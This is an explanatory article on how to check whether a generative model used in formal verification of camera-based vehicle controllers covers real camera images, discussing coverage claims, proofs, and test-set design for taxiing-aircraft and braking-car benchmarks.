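# Measuring whether a generative model covers real camera images

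## What a proof over generated images says about a real camera

A growing number of vehicles use a camera to steer or brake. A neural network turns each image into a command, the command moves the vehicle, and the camera takes its next image from the vehicle's new position. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command affects the next image. An aircraft that taxis itself along a runway can work this way, and so can a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle ahead.

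Engineers usually test such a loop by running it, in a simulator or outdoors, from as many starting points as is practical. With formal verification, they try to prove that no run from a given set of starting points ever reaches an unsafe state. The methods work reasonably well for networks whose input is a short list of numbers. The engineer describes a set of inputs as a box (for example, position between 2 and 3 metres and speed between 5 and 6 metres per second). A program called a verifier then computes an interval guaranteed to contain every command the network could give for inputs in that box. Applying the equations of motion to the box and the interval gives a set of possible next states, and the verifier repeats the process from there. Because it always rounds outwards, the computed sets contain every state the vehicle could reach, and possibly some it could not, so if they contain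 no unsafe states, the vehicle will not reach one.

### Why nobody can write down the images

With a camera, the recipe fails at its first step because nobody knows which set of inputs to use. One would like to prove, for example, that the network steers right on every image that looks like a runway seen from two metres left of the centreline. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels is a list of 128 numbers. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are 2^1024 possible images, more than 10^308, and no known formula picks out the ones that look like a runway.

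Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) start from this gap in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*. Using the example of a driving camera, they explain that the phrase "all images with a car five metres ahead" has no precise meaning in pixels, because the picture also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

Letting each pixel in one photograph vary by a few grey levels covers sensor noise but not a shadow that has moved. If the pixel ranges are wide enough to include the moved shadow, almost all the images they allow look like static. Geometry can help where the scene is orderly. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) credit earlier work with good geometric bounds on the images for runway landing and lane keeping, but add that such bounds work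 poorly in unstructured surroundings.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided the problem by replacing the camera with a neural network. This *generator*, written g(s, z), takes a physical state s and a few extra numbers z, called the *latent*, and outputs an image. The latent represents whatever makes two images taken at the same state differ, such as the lighting or how far down the runway the aircraft has rolled. Katz and colleagues obtained the generator from a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), in which one network produces images for given states while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other.

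A generated image has the same format as a camera image, so it can be fed directly to the controller. Connecting the generator to the controller makes a single network that maps (s, z) to a command. With two state variables and two latents, this network has four inputs, compared with 128 for the controller alone, and the engineer can again write down a box, with one interval for each state variable and latent.

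The *latent box* is the set of latent values that the proof covers. The generator's *range* is the set of all images it produces from the states and latent values in the proof. The *surrogate system* is the closed loop of dynamics, controller and generator, without a camera, and whatever the verifier proves is a theorem about this system.

The surrogate system lets the latent take any value in its box at every step, regardless of its previous value. Real daylight does not change that abruptly, so the surrogate system includes image sequences that no camera would record. These extra sequences make the proof conservative. But if the generator's range is missing some real camera images, the real system could be unsafe on those images despite the proof, and the verifier's calculation cannot detect that they are missing.

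### The taxiing aircraft

The system that Katz and colleagues studied has become a standard test case. An aircraft rolls along a runway at a constant 5 metres per second. Two numbers describe its state: the crosstrack position p, which is its sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. A camera on the right wing takes colour images, and a preprocessing step crops and shrinks them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane; Katz and colleagues used 10,000 of them. A small network estimates the state from each image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates, p̂ and θ̂, into a steering angle:

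φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The controller sets a new φ once a second. In between, the aircraft moves in steps of Δt = 0.05 seconds, with v for its speed and L for the 5 metres between its front and back wheels:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

The image enters these equations only through φ, so two images that lead to the same steering angle have the same effect on the aircraft's path, however different they look.

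Before attempting a proof, Katz and colleagues trained a smaller, simpler network to imitate the images of their GAN, which was hard for the verifier to handle. The proof covers this smaller network rather than the original GAN. It also covers a narrower range of latents. Each of the two latents ranged from −1 to 1 in training but only from −0.8 to 0.8 in the proof, which is 64% of the area of the training square. The proof therefore excludes any image that the generator can make only from latents outside the smaller square.

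Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every latent in the box. The equations of motion turn those bounds into a list of cells that the aircraft might occupy next, and together the lists form a map of all possible moves between cells. Searching this map backwards from the runway's edges, 10 metres either side of the centreline, finds every cell from which the aircraft might run off. From any other cell, it provably stays on the runway. Searching forwards from all positions within 10 metres of the centreline and all headings within 10 degrees shows that the aircraft ends up in a small group of cells around the centreline and remains there.

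The set of safe starting states is large. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis with somewhat different tools and verified 90% of the cells, including every position on the runway as long as the heading error is small enough. When they raised the rate at which the controller updates its steering, the verified share fell to 76% at ten updates a second and to zero at a hundred, although faster updates normally improve control. The verifier rounds outward at every update, and at a hundred updates a second the accumulated rounding is too large for it to verify any cell, so an unverified cell may still be safe.

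### The braking car

Cai and colleagues added a harder case, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to the obstacle (0 to 60 metres) and the car's speed (0 to 30 metres per second). They divided the range of states into 10,000 cells. Images are 32 by 32 pixels, in a grey and a colour version, and the generator takes the distance and four latents as input. With grey images and 20 control steps a second, they proved 2,669 cells safe and found crashes by simulation in 3,463, leaving 3,868 unresolved.

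The proof in this benchmark confines each of the four latents to within ±0.01. In training, the latents are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so each typically lies between −2 and 2, and all four fall within ±0.01 in only about four of every billion draws. How much the images vary within that range depends on the network, but they probably vary very little, in which case the proof covers something close to a single image for each distance.

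### Two useless generators

Whether a small range is a fault depends on what one wants from a generator, and two measures assess realism and range separately. *Precision* is the share of generated images that look real, and *recall* is the share of real images that the model can produce. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi and colleagues, 2018) brought the pair into the study of generative models because a single score could not distinguish different kinds of failure. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines precision more exactly as the probability that a random generated image falls within the support of the real distribution, meaning the set of images that the real source can yield. Recall is the probability that a random real image falls within the support of the model's distribution.

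Suppose a generator has memorised one real runway image for each state and reproduces it whatever the latent. Its precision is 100%, since every output is a real camera image, but its recall is close to zero. The verifier has to check only one image, and hence one steering angle, per state, so the proof succeeds if the controller handles those images well. Now suppose the real aircraft reaches the same spot an hour later, when a hangar's shadow lies across the centreline, and the controller responds to the shadow by steering towards the grass. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that image because the generator never produces it.

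Suppose instead that a generator can produce every possible 8 by 16 image at every state. Its recall is 100%, so a proof over its range would hold for any camera, in any weather, with or without shadows. But there will be no such proof, because those 2^1024 images include patterns of static on which the network outputs a position far to the left when the aircraft is far to the right. The verifier has to allow for these images at every step, so it marks almost every cell as possibly unsafe. The engineer also could not keep the generator's input short, since a generator that reaches every image needs as many free numbers as there are pixels.

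Low precision makes a proof harder to get. It also makes failures harder to interpret, because a crash in the surrogate system may depend on images that no camera would take. If the proof succeeds anyway, low precision does not weaken it. Low recall makes a proof easier to get, but the proof does not cover the real vehicle when its camera takes an image that the generator cannot produce. Anyone who wants to rely on a finished proof therefore needs to know the recall.

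Real generators can drift towards either extreme. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes mode dropping, where a model omits whole kinds of image but keeps full precision, from mode invention, where it adds kinds that do not exist but keeps full recall. Engineers can also deliberately push a model towards high precision and low recall by restricting its latents, which is called truncation. Shrinking the latent box before a proof is much the same operation. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues fully truncated a face generator, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the truncation, recall rose and precision fell, but recall stayed well below 100% even with no truncation.

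Researchers disagree about whether latents help or harm verification. Geng and colleagues argue that they harm it because nobody knows what the latents mean physically, so engineers choose wide intervals for them, and the range of generated images grows far beyond what the camera produces. The braking benchmark's interval of ±0.01 is hard to reconcile with this argument. Geng and colleagues drop the latents and generate one image per state. On four control tasks, their bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a conditional GAN. This approach is legitimate under their definition of the camera, which treats the image as a function of the vehicle's state alone. Outdoors, that assumption fails whenever the light changes, and a generator with one image per state then has the same problem as the memorising generator above.

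Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make that objection in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They keep the latents but tie each one to a physical quantity. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A reader can at least tell which conditions a box of these latent values is meant to contain.

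### What the authors themselves claim

None of these groups claims to have proved anything about a real camera. Katz and colleagues say their guarantee holds for the images their generator can produce, so they also measured how far real frames lie from generated ones. Cai and colleagues write that "safety of the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world", and present their method as analysis that goes beyond simulation and tests.

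In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell of the grey braking benchmark, with 6,536 proved safe and 3,464 containing a crash, using 1,043 GPU-hours. They still used the generator that Cai and colleagues had released. When they compared its output with simulator frames at the same distances, it scored 0.449 on structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Differences in scenery may account for part of the shortfall, because they rendered the frames themselves and held the latents at the centre of their range. Still, the complete result is about a surrogate system whose generator, in their judgement, reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure.

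Their own generators score higher, 0.713 in grey and 0.823 in colour. But they report that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated frames. The taxi images are simulated too. So in both benchmarks, the "real" images available for checking a generator come from a rendering program, which leaves a further gap between those images and what a physical camera on a wing would capture.

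## Stating the coverage claim to be tested

Real camera frames do not lie exactly in the range of any practical generator, however well trained. A testable coverage claim therefore needs a limit on how far a real frame can be from the generator's nearest output and still count as covered.

### Why exact containment fails

The four-input generator in the taxi proof is a plain network with four hidden layers of 256 units, according to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and applies a single linear map, plus a constant, within each. A linear map cannot increase the number of dimensions, so the generator's range consists of flat pieces with at most four dimensions each, in a 128-dimensional pixel space.

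Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved more generally that when a network built from linear maps and the usual nonlinearities has fewer inputs than outputs, its range has zero volume in the output space. They point out that this needs a proof because some continuous functions, such as Peano's space-filling curve, map a one-dimensional input onto a whole square. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) applies the same reasoning to BigGAN, a much larger image generator.

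Sensor noise changes each pixel separately, so it moves a frame in all 128 directions, at most four of which run along the range. Even if the noise-free picture lay exactly on the range, the noisy one would lie off it with probability one. (This is an idealisation for a camera that rounds to 256 grey levels, but four adjustable numbers will hardly ever reproduce 128 recorded values.) If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel and the range is nearly flat nearby, the noisy picture lies about σ√124, or eleven times σ, from the range. In the grey braking benchmark, with 1,024 pixels and five generator inputs, the distance is about 32 times σ. A tolerance that suits one image size therefore cannot simply be reused for another.

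Testing whether real and generated images can be told apart does not help either, because an excellent generator does no better than a hopeless one. Arjovsky and Bottou froze a GAN's generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data, and each time trained a new network to separate its images from real ones. Each new network soon made almost no errors, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is typically infinite between distributions on two such thin sets, even if the sets lie arbitrarily close together.

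Distance does separate them. For a real image x taken at state s, the *projection distance* is

d(x, s) = min over z in the latent box of ‖x − g(s, z)‖

and the image counts as covered if d(x, s) is at most the *tolerance* ε. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed an equivalent test for generators that imitate changes to a photograph, such as new lighting. Under their "necessary subset" property, the generated set must contain an image within a stated error of the real altered photograph.

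The minimum is taken only over the latent box, because the proof doesn't cover anything outside it. In Wong and Kolter's tests on small photographs with artificial corruptions, the reconstruction error was 0.001 when an encoder could choose latents freely and 0.005 when latents were limited to the permitted region.

### Three claims of different strength

"The generator covers the camera" can mean at least three things.

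- Universal claim: every image that the camera could take, at any state in the proof, has d(x, s) ≤ ε.
- Probabilistic claim: a new real image has d(x, s) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α.
- Per-condition claim: for each condition on a written list, such as night, rain or glare, a new real image taken in that condition has d(x, s) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α.

A safety proof would ideally rest on the universal claim, which implies the other two. A single uncovered image refutes this claim, but no finite number of covered images can establish it. The claim also requires a definition of which images are possible. For example, the training images for the taxi generator all come from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the definition determines whether the claim applies to the same stretch under snow.

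Establishing the universal claim by argument instead of by sampling would require a mathematical model of the camera and everything in front of it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) calls how to build provably conservative models of camera sensing and learned perception an open question, citing the uncertainty of the environment, including the weather, and the complexity of the perception networks.

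A finite sample can support the probabilistic claim, with a confidence that depends on the sample's size, provided that the test and future images come from the same source. However, the uncovered images that the claim permits may all be of one kind. If α is 0.05 and 4% of the images are taken at night, the claim can be true even if the generator covers no night images. An aircraft taxiing at night takes only night images, so the proof would not apply to any part of its run.

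The per-condition claim closes this gap for the conditions on the list. A finite sample can support it too, but each condition needs its own sample, so the test needs more images in total. If the listed conditions don't overlap and together include everything the vehicle will meet, the probabilistic claim follows for any mixture of them, because overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each condition. An airport that adds night flights would not have to repeat the test. But the claim does not apply to unlisted conditions, and failures can still cluster within a listed one, for example on wet nights.

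### From covered images to covered states

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, write the universal claim as a formula and prove what follows from it. They describe the real camera as an unknown function h(s, ω), where ω is the environment: whatever affects the picture apart from the state. Their Assumption 1 is

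sup over s and ω of ( inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ) ≤ ε

Here inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, extended to cases where a value is approached without being reached. For each state and environment, the inner part finds the latent whose image is nearest to the real one, so the latent can differ for every combination of state and environment. The outer part then takes the worst result over all states and environments.

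Assumption 1 concerns only recall. *Universality Theorems for Generative Models* (2019) uses the Hausdorff distance, a related two-sided measure that is zero only if the generator reproduces the set of real images exactly. A generator that produces every real image and some impossible ones has a positive Hausdorff distance but still satisfies Assumption 1 with ε = 0.

Write π for the controller and f for the dynamics, so that a vehicle at state s with image o moves to f(s, π(o)). Starting from s₀, the states that the real vehicle can reach are

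S₀ = {s₀}

Sₜ₊₁ = all f(s, π(h(s, ω))), for s in Sₜ and any environment ω

In the surrogate system, every image within ε of a generated one takes the place of the real image:

Ŝ₀ = {s₀}

Ŝₜ₊₁ = all f(s, π(o)), for s in Ŝₜ and any image o within ε of g(s, z) for some latent z

Ma and colleagues prove by induction on t (Theorem 4.1) that, under Assumption 1, the surrogate's reachable set contains every state the real vehicle can reach within a given number of steps.

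1. At t = 0 both sets contain s₀ and nothing else.
2. Suppose that Sₜ lies inside Ŝₜ, and take any state s′ in Sₜ₊₁. By definition there is a state s in Sₜ and an environment ω with s′ = f(s, π(h(s, ω))).
3. Since Sₜ lies inside Ŝₜ, the state s is also in Ŝₜ.
4. By Assumption 1, there is a latent z for which the real image h(s, ω) is within ε of g(s, z). (The minimum exists because the latent box is closed and bounded and the generator is continuous.)
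5. So h(s, ω) is one of the images o in the definition of Ŝₜ₊₁. Applying the controller and the dynamics to it gives s′, which is therefore in Ŝₜ₊₁.

If the verifier finds no unsafe state in the surrogate's sets, the real sets contain none either. In their version of step 4, Ma and colleagues omit the ±ε and write that the real image belongs to g(s, z). This looks like a slip, and restoring the ±ε repairs the argument.

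The proof has to include the ±ε margin. The taxi and braking proofs described earlier cover only the generated images, with no margin around them. Even if someone established the universal claim for those generators with a very small ε, step 5 would fail, because the real image would still lie just outside the set that the verifier examined. Including the margin makes the verifier's task harder.

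Step 4 also needs the universal claim. Under the probabilistic claim, each new image has up to an α chance that no latent produces an output within ε of it, and once such an image appears, the theorem no longer applies. Ma and colleagues take Assumption 1 as a premise. They say that in practice it depends on having enough training data, a rich enough network and enough latents, and they report no measured value of ε.

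Wong and Kolter get closer to deriving such a bound from training. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, in which a second network, the encoder, proposes latents for a given image. They prove that some latent within a computable radius gives an image whose squared distance from the real one is at most the mean squared reconstruction error divided by a constant below 1. A constant nearer to 1 tightens the distance bound but requires a larger radius, and hence a larger latent region to verify. However, the theorem uses the reconstruction error on the specific image being covered. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the condition as a bound on the average loss over the whole population of images, but individual images can still have a large error when the average is small. Coverage of images that nobody has collected yet must therefore still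 be estimated by sampling.

### A new latent at every step

The induction applies Assumption 1 separately at each step, so the latent that matches the real image at one moment may be unrelated to the latent a second later. The taxi system needs this freedom because its latents mainly represent the distance rolled down the runway, which changes from frame to frame and determines how much of a centreline dash is in view.

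The surrogate system already allows the latents to change between time steps. Cai and colleagues define a reachable state with a separate environment variable for every time step, and when they join several control steps into one large network, they give each copy of the generator its own latents. A verifier that used one latent for the whole run would examine fewer image sequences, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the real sequence is among them.

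If each run has a single latent, then each environment must have one latent that works at every state the vehicle passes through. This is a stronger requirement because the latent must be fixed before the states are known. It might hold where the latent is a slowly changing physical quantity, such as the height of the sun. Testing it would require whole drives. The frame-by-frame version is easier to test because it uses separate frames, and each latent has to match only one of them.

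### Why the match must come from the same state

In Assumption 1, the real and generated images share the same state s. Katz and colleagues follow this when they measure recall, searching only over latents and fixing the state at the value recorded with the image. Searching over states too would give smaller distances and make coverage look better, but it could hide the errors that endanger the vehicle.

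Suppose a knock turns the taxiing aircraft's camera by 5 degrees on its mount. When the aircraft points straight down the runway, the camera now takes nearly the same picture that the generator produces for a heading error of 5 degrees. A search over all states therefore finds a generated picture at a distance close to zero for almost every frame.

The controller, however, now overestimates the heading error by 5 degrees. Under the steering rule φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, the aircraft stops turning only when −0.74 p − 0.44 × 5 = 0, so it settles at p ≈ −3, about three metres to one side of the centreline. According to the proof, it should end up close to the centreline. At a heading error of zero, the verifier checked only pictures generated for a heading error of zero, to within one cell width, and the real picture is far from all of them. A search with the state held fixed would report that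 large distance.

If the match is at another state s″, the controller's command is close to one the verifier examined at s″. But the vehicle applies the command at s, where the same steering angle may be wrong.

The requirement makes accurate state records necessary. A simulator provides the exact state, but on a physical vehicle someone has to measure or estimate it, as Ma and colleagues did by hand for 400 images from a model car. If the true state is known only within a margin, a cautious tester can compute the projection distance at every state in that margin and keep the largest, which is at least as large as the distance at the true state. Keeping the smallest would reintroduce a milder form of the error with the turned camera.

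### Pixels, features or commands

The induction uses no property of the distance, so it works for any measure of difference between images, provided that the test and the enlarged set in the proof use the same one. The choice of measure affects how large the enlarged set is and whether a verifier can handle it.

When distances are measured in pixels, the conclusion holds for any controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller can keep the old measurements and need only repeat the proof. But pixel distance can be defined in several ways. Katz and colleagues use Euclidean distance, scaled so that turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. A change of about 23 grey levels in each of 128 pixels gives the same distance. Ma and colleagues do not specify a norm, though the expression g(s, z) ± ε suggests a separate interval for each pixel, which is also the easiest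 form for a verifier to handle. Replacing one definition with the other can make a proof fail. For example, intervals that include every image within Euclidean distance 1 must let each pixel range from black to white, so they include every possible image.

Pixel distance also weights all pixels equally. A slight brightness change across the whole frame can produce a large distance without changing the steering, while altering a few pixels on the centreline produces a small distance but may cause a wrong turn.

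Feature-space distances, which compare the outputs of a pretrained vision network, usually agree better with what people notice. They are hard to use in a proof because many different pixel patterns have nearly the same features, and the controller may respond differently to each. The enlarged set would have to include all those patterns, and the verifier would have to analyse the vision network to describe the set. But a controller that takes those same features as its input cannot distinguish two images with identical features, so the theorem applies with features in place of pixels. For other controllers, a small feature distance is evidence that two images look alike, but it does not bound the command.

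The third option is to compare commands. The *action error* is the difference between π(h(s, ω)) and π(g(s, z)). In both benchmarks the image affects the vehicle only through the controller's command, so if there is always a latent that keeps this difference below a number η, the engineer can widen the verifier's interval of commands by η on each side without changing the images. The same induction then works, with nearby commands in place of nearby images. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) uses this approach for a related problem, in which simpler controllers with low-dimensional inputs replace one that reads images. Its "action-based discrepancy" is the largest difference between the simpler controllers' commands and the original controller's over a set of starting states, at each time up to a horizon. The method expands the reachable sets by that amount at every step. A second version compares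 whole trajectories and widens the final result once.

In their work on automated landing, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyze the vision system's outputs instead of comparing images. For each state, they construct a set meant to contain every output the system may produce there. They then look for the range of lighting and other conditions in which the aircraft remains stable under every output in the set.

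Comparing commands gives the smallest enlargement that still supports a proof, but the measurement is valid for only one controller. It can also make a poor generator look good. A steering command is a single number, so a generator with two latents to adjust may well produce an unrealistic image that happens to lead to the right command. This does no harm for a tested image, since the vehicle moves the same way. But a small action error is weak evidence of how well the generator would work with a retrained controller, which might respond quite differently to the real image and the generated one.

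## Choosing the real images to test against

Computing a projection distance requires a real image and the state at which the camera took it, so any test of coverage starts with collecting images labelled with their states. In most published tests, as in the taxi study, the "real" images come from a simulator. Besides X-Plane, groups use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, or Gym, a set of simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with built-in code for drawing images. Only one of the groups below used a physical camera.

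| Study | Images | Did training use them? | Source of the state | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | 10,000 X-Plane frames from 200 metres of one runway | Yes, all of them | Simulator | The generator reproduces the frames it learned from |
| Akinwande and colleagues, taxiing | 1,002 of the same frames | No for their own models, yes for the generator from the original proof | Simulator | The model fills in correctly between similar simulated frames |
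| Akinwande and colleagues, braking | 2,487 CARLA frames from 50 separate drives | No for their own models, unknown for the older generators | Simulator | The model copes with new drives in the same simulated town |
| Geng and colleagues | Gym drawings and CARLA frames | No | Simulator | The model has learned the rendering program's output |
| Ma and colleagues, model car | 400 camera frames from a miniature city | Yes, for fine-tuning | Labelled by hand | The generator can reproduce that camera's pictures of that city, though not necessarily new ones |

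### What a simulator can stand in for

Besides recording exact states, a simulator can place the aircraft at the runway's edge with its nose towards the grass, then repeat the scene with the sun in a different position. Collecting such frames outdoors would be slow and sometimes dangerous. However, a simulator's images don't come from a real camera. Geng and colleagues call their measure fidelity to the real camera, but in the cart-and-pole task each image is a drawing that depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle.

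*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of rendering program matters. The researchers fed the same aircraft positions to two flight simulators and three virtual globes, which build their scenery from satellite photographs, and trained runway detectors on the images. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on all four other sources. The experiment tested detection rather than coverage, and it didn't compare the rendering programs with a camera. The detectors also worked on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The gap between programs may be smaller for the taxi frames, because shrinking them to 8 by 16 grey pixels removes most of the texture.

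A measurement on simulated frames can still bear on a camera if some of them have a camera frame taken at the same state. Write x for the camera frame and y for its simulated twin. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, s) ≤ ‖x − y‖ + d(y, s)

so the camera frame counts as covered whenever the two terms on the right add up to at most ε. Anyone who has the camera frame and its state can measure d(x, s) directly, of course. The inequality helps when pairs are scarce and the first term looks stable enough to assume for simulated frames without a twin, though that assumption needs evidence of its own.

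### A dataset with both kinds of image

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset of rendered and camera images for runway landing. The training set has 14,433 images from Google Earth Studio, showing 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 more rendered images, of 79 runways at 40 airports, and 103 frames from videos of real landings on 38 runways. (The paper gives the test set total as 2,315, which is nine fewer than the sum of these parts.) Five runways appear in both the rendered training images and the real frames, so that others can train a detector on renderings of a runway and test it on real frames of the same one. Ducoffe and colleagues define this task but report no results for it, so they don't measure the gap between rendered and camera images.

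The pairing is too loose for a coverage test because the videos come from the web, without the aircraft's position or a description of the camera. The closest substitute for distance is the time left to landing. People marked the runway's four corners by hand, and an engineer could try to estimate the aircraft's position from these. But at 5 kilometres, a 45-metre-wide runway spans only about 15 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame, assuming a 60-degree field of view. If the estimate relies on the runway's width, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by more than 300 metres.

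In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues treat the difference between rendered and camera images as something to reduce. They add flight-simulator images to a few annotated real ones and test their detectors on night images, which the real training data lacked. They report that detection was accurate and that adapting the detector to the new kind of image helped. However, a detector can succeed on two images with very different pixel values, so its accuracy doesn't limit how large a projection distance can be.

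### Images the generator has already seen

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* tests recall on the training images, assuming they are representative of what the controller will see. This is enough to reject a bad generator. One of the two candidates produced only views that fall between the centreline dashes, which showed up as larger distances to the training images. A generator that can't reproduce its own training images is unlikely to do better on new ones. Small distances are weaker evidence of good coverage, because training pushed the network towards those same images.

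Later figures give weak evidence that testing on training images makes little difference for the taxi data. Akinwande and colleagues set aside 1,002 of the 10,000 frames and retrained the original GAN without them. Its root mean square error on those frames was 0.0414, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The smaller generator from the original proof, which is derived from a GAN trained on all the frames, scored 0.0407. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in design and both ran with their latents fixed at the centre of the range, so neither figure is a projection distance.

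The held-out taxi frames are also easy. The original states are spread evenly over 22 metres of sideways position and 60 degrees of heading, so a typical held-out frame has about twelve training frames within half a metre and one degree, all from the same 200 metres of runway. A low error on these frames shows that the model interpolates well, but not how it would do on another runway or on the same one under a different sky.

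Camera frames take effort to label, which makes it more tempting to train on all of them. Ma and colleagues collected 20,000 labelled frames in each of their two simulators but only 400 in the miniature city. They fine-tuned their CARLA generator on those 400 and report no separate test of it on camera images. One compromise would be cross-validation, which here could mean dividing the frames into four groups, fine-tuning four times, and testing each time on the group left out. Every frame would then be used in a test, but the safety proof is about the final generator, which differs slightly from the four tested.

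### Why neighbouring frames must stay together

Holding frames out does little good if almost identical frames remain in the training set. Engineers call this leakage.

Suppose a car makes one 20-second drive on each of ten days, recording 20 frames a second, for a total of 4,000 frames. The light differs each day, and the generator can reproduce only the light of the days it trained on. If a tester sets aside 800 frames at random, the training set still includes frames from all ten days, and about 96% of the test frames have at least one training frame a twentieth of a second away. The measured coverage is 100%. If the tester instead sets aside two whole days, which is also 800 frames, the measured coverage is zero. Coverage of frames from an eleventh day would also be zero, because the light would be new to the generator.

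Real generators fall between these extremes, but the remedy is the same. For the braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 simulated drives and sampled one sun height for each. They assigned whole drives to training (150), validation (40) and testing (50). Splitting the frames at random would have put frames with the same sun height, taken at almost the same distance from the obstacle, in both the training and test sets. However, all the drives took place in one simulated town, so the test covers new drives and lighting but not new towns.

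Bougacha and colleagues split their data by airport, with about half of their 260 airports in the training set and the rest in the test set, so no runway appears in both. The right unit to split by depends on the claim. A generator for a single runway can be trained and tested on that runway if the training and test images come from different days, but one meant for any airport must be tested on airports it has never seen. Splitting by larger units leaves fewer independent samples, and 800 frames from two days support a much weaker statistical bound than 800 frames from 800 days.

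### When the recorded state is wrong

Because the search holds the state fixed, an error in the recorded value counts against the generator. Suppose a taxiing aircraft is 2.3 metres from the centreline but is logged at 2.0, and the generator is perfect. If every 10 centimetres of sideways movement changes the image by 0.2, and the latents cannot make up for the shift, the nearest image generated at 2.0 metres is 0.6 away from the real one. With a tolerance of 0.5, the real image counts as uncovered, although the generator reproduces it exactly at 2.3 metres.

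If the tester knows that the log is accurate to within r = 0.3 metres, one correction is to search all positions from 1.7 to 2.3 metres and keep the smallest distance, which here is zero. Keeping the largest, the cautious rule from the previous section, would give 1.2. With the smallest distance, the proof must cover more images. The matching image belongs to a state within r of the recorded one, and the true state may be up to r from the recorded one in the opposite direction, so the matching and true states can be 2r apart. At each state, the verifier must therefore include the images generated for every state within 2r, with the ±ε margin around each. The induction then works as before, with the dynamics still starting from the true state.

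In the taxi example, 2r is 0.6 metres. The steering rule multiplies the estimated position by 0.74, so the interval of possible steering angles grows by about 0.44 degrees on each side, even if the network estimates position perfectly from every picture. The verifier has to allow for this at every update, so it will probably prove fewer cells safe. A tester who searches the neighbourhood but leaves the proof unchanged could pass a camera whose pictures are shifted by 30 centimetres.

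Neither rule reveals an error that all the labels share. If every label for the miniature-city frames placed the lane's centre 3 centimetres too far left, the generator would learn the shift and still agree with the test labels. The distances would be small, but the proof would apply to positions 3 centimetres from the true ones. Measuring the test states with a different instrument from the one used for training would expose the shift.

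Simulated labels also need checking when frames and coordinates come from different programs. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates can fall on slightly different spots in different image sources, and that a misalignment of a few metres at a runway corner made a label unusable. For each source, they pointed a virtual camera straight down at each end of each runway, located the painted markings in the image, and computed separate corner coordinates. Geng and colleagues accepted a small mismatch in their braking test. When they compared whole trajectories, the camera image at each step was the stored frame whose distance to the obstacle was the closest match.

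### Which conditions the set must contain

Claims about coverage in each condition require a list of conditions, written before anyone collects frames. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. For landing, Bougacha and colleagues include the geometry (for example, from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold and within 3 degrees to either side), the runway markings and the weather. They also cite Cappi and colleagues, who turned such limits on a system into requirements on its images, using the first LARD dataset as an example.

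The list of conditions should come from the vehicle's intended use, but it often depends on the available tools. Bougacha and colleagues kept to ideal weather partly because some of their image sources cannot show night scenes or bad weather. The main task in LARD assumes clear daylight, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Good coverage of such images does not support any claim about rain.

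Cleaning a dataset can also remove conditions that the test should cover. Bougacha and colleagues discarded rendered images with missing or badly degraded runway markings. That makes sense when the damage comes from a poor satellite picture, but doing the same with camera frames would remove those that show worn markings, which a coverage test should include. A tester who has to discard frames with unusable state labels should record how many were discarded under each condition, since heavy rain, for example, may have spoiled the labels.

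The set must also include images from the edges of the state space, because the proof covers those states. Ordinary drives supply few such images, since a competent driver seldom goes there. In the taxi study, the training image farthest from the range of the generator used in the proof came from near the edge. To cover the edges in simulation, Akinwande and colleagues varied the starting points of their drives over distances of 5 to 60 metres and speeds of 2 to 30 metres a second. With a real vehicle, someone has to drive into the edge states deliberately.

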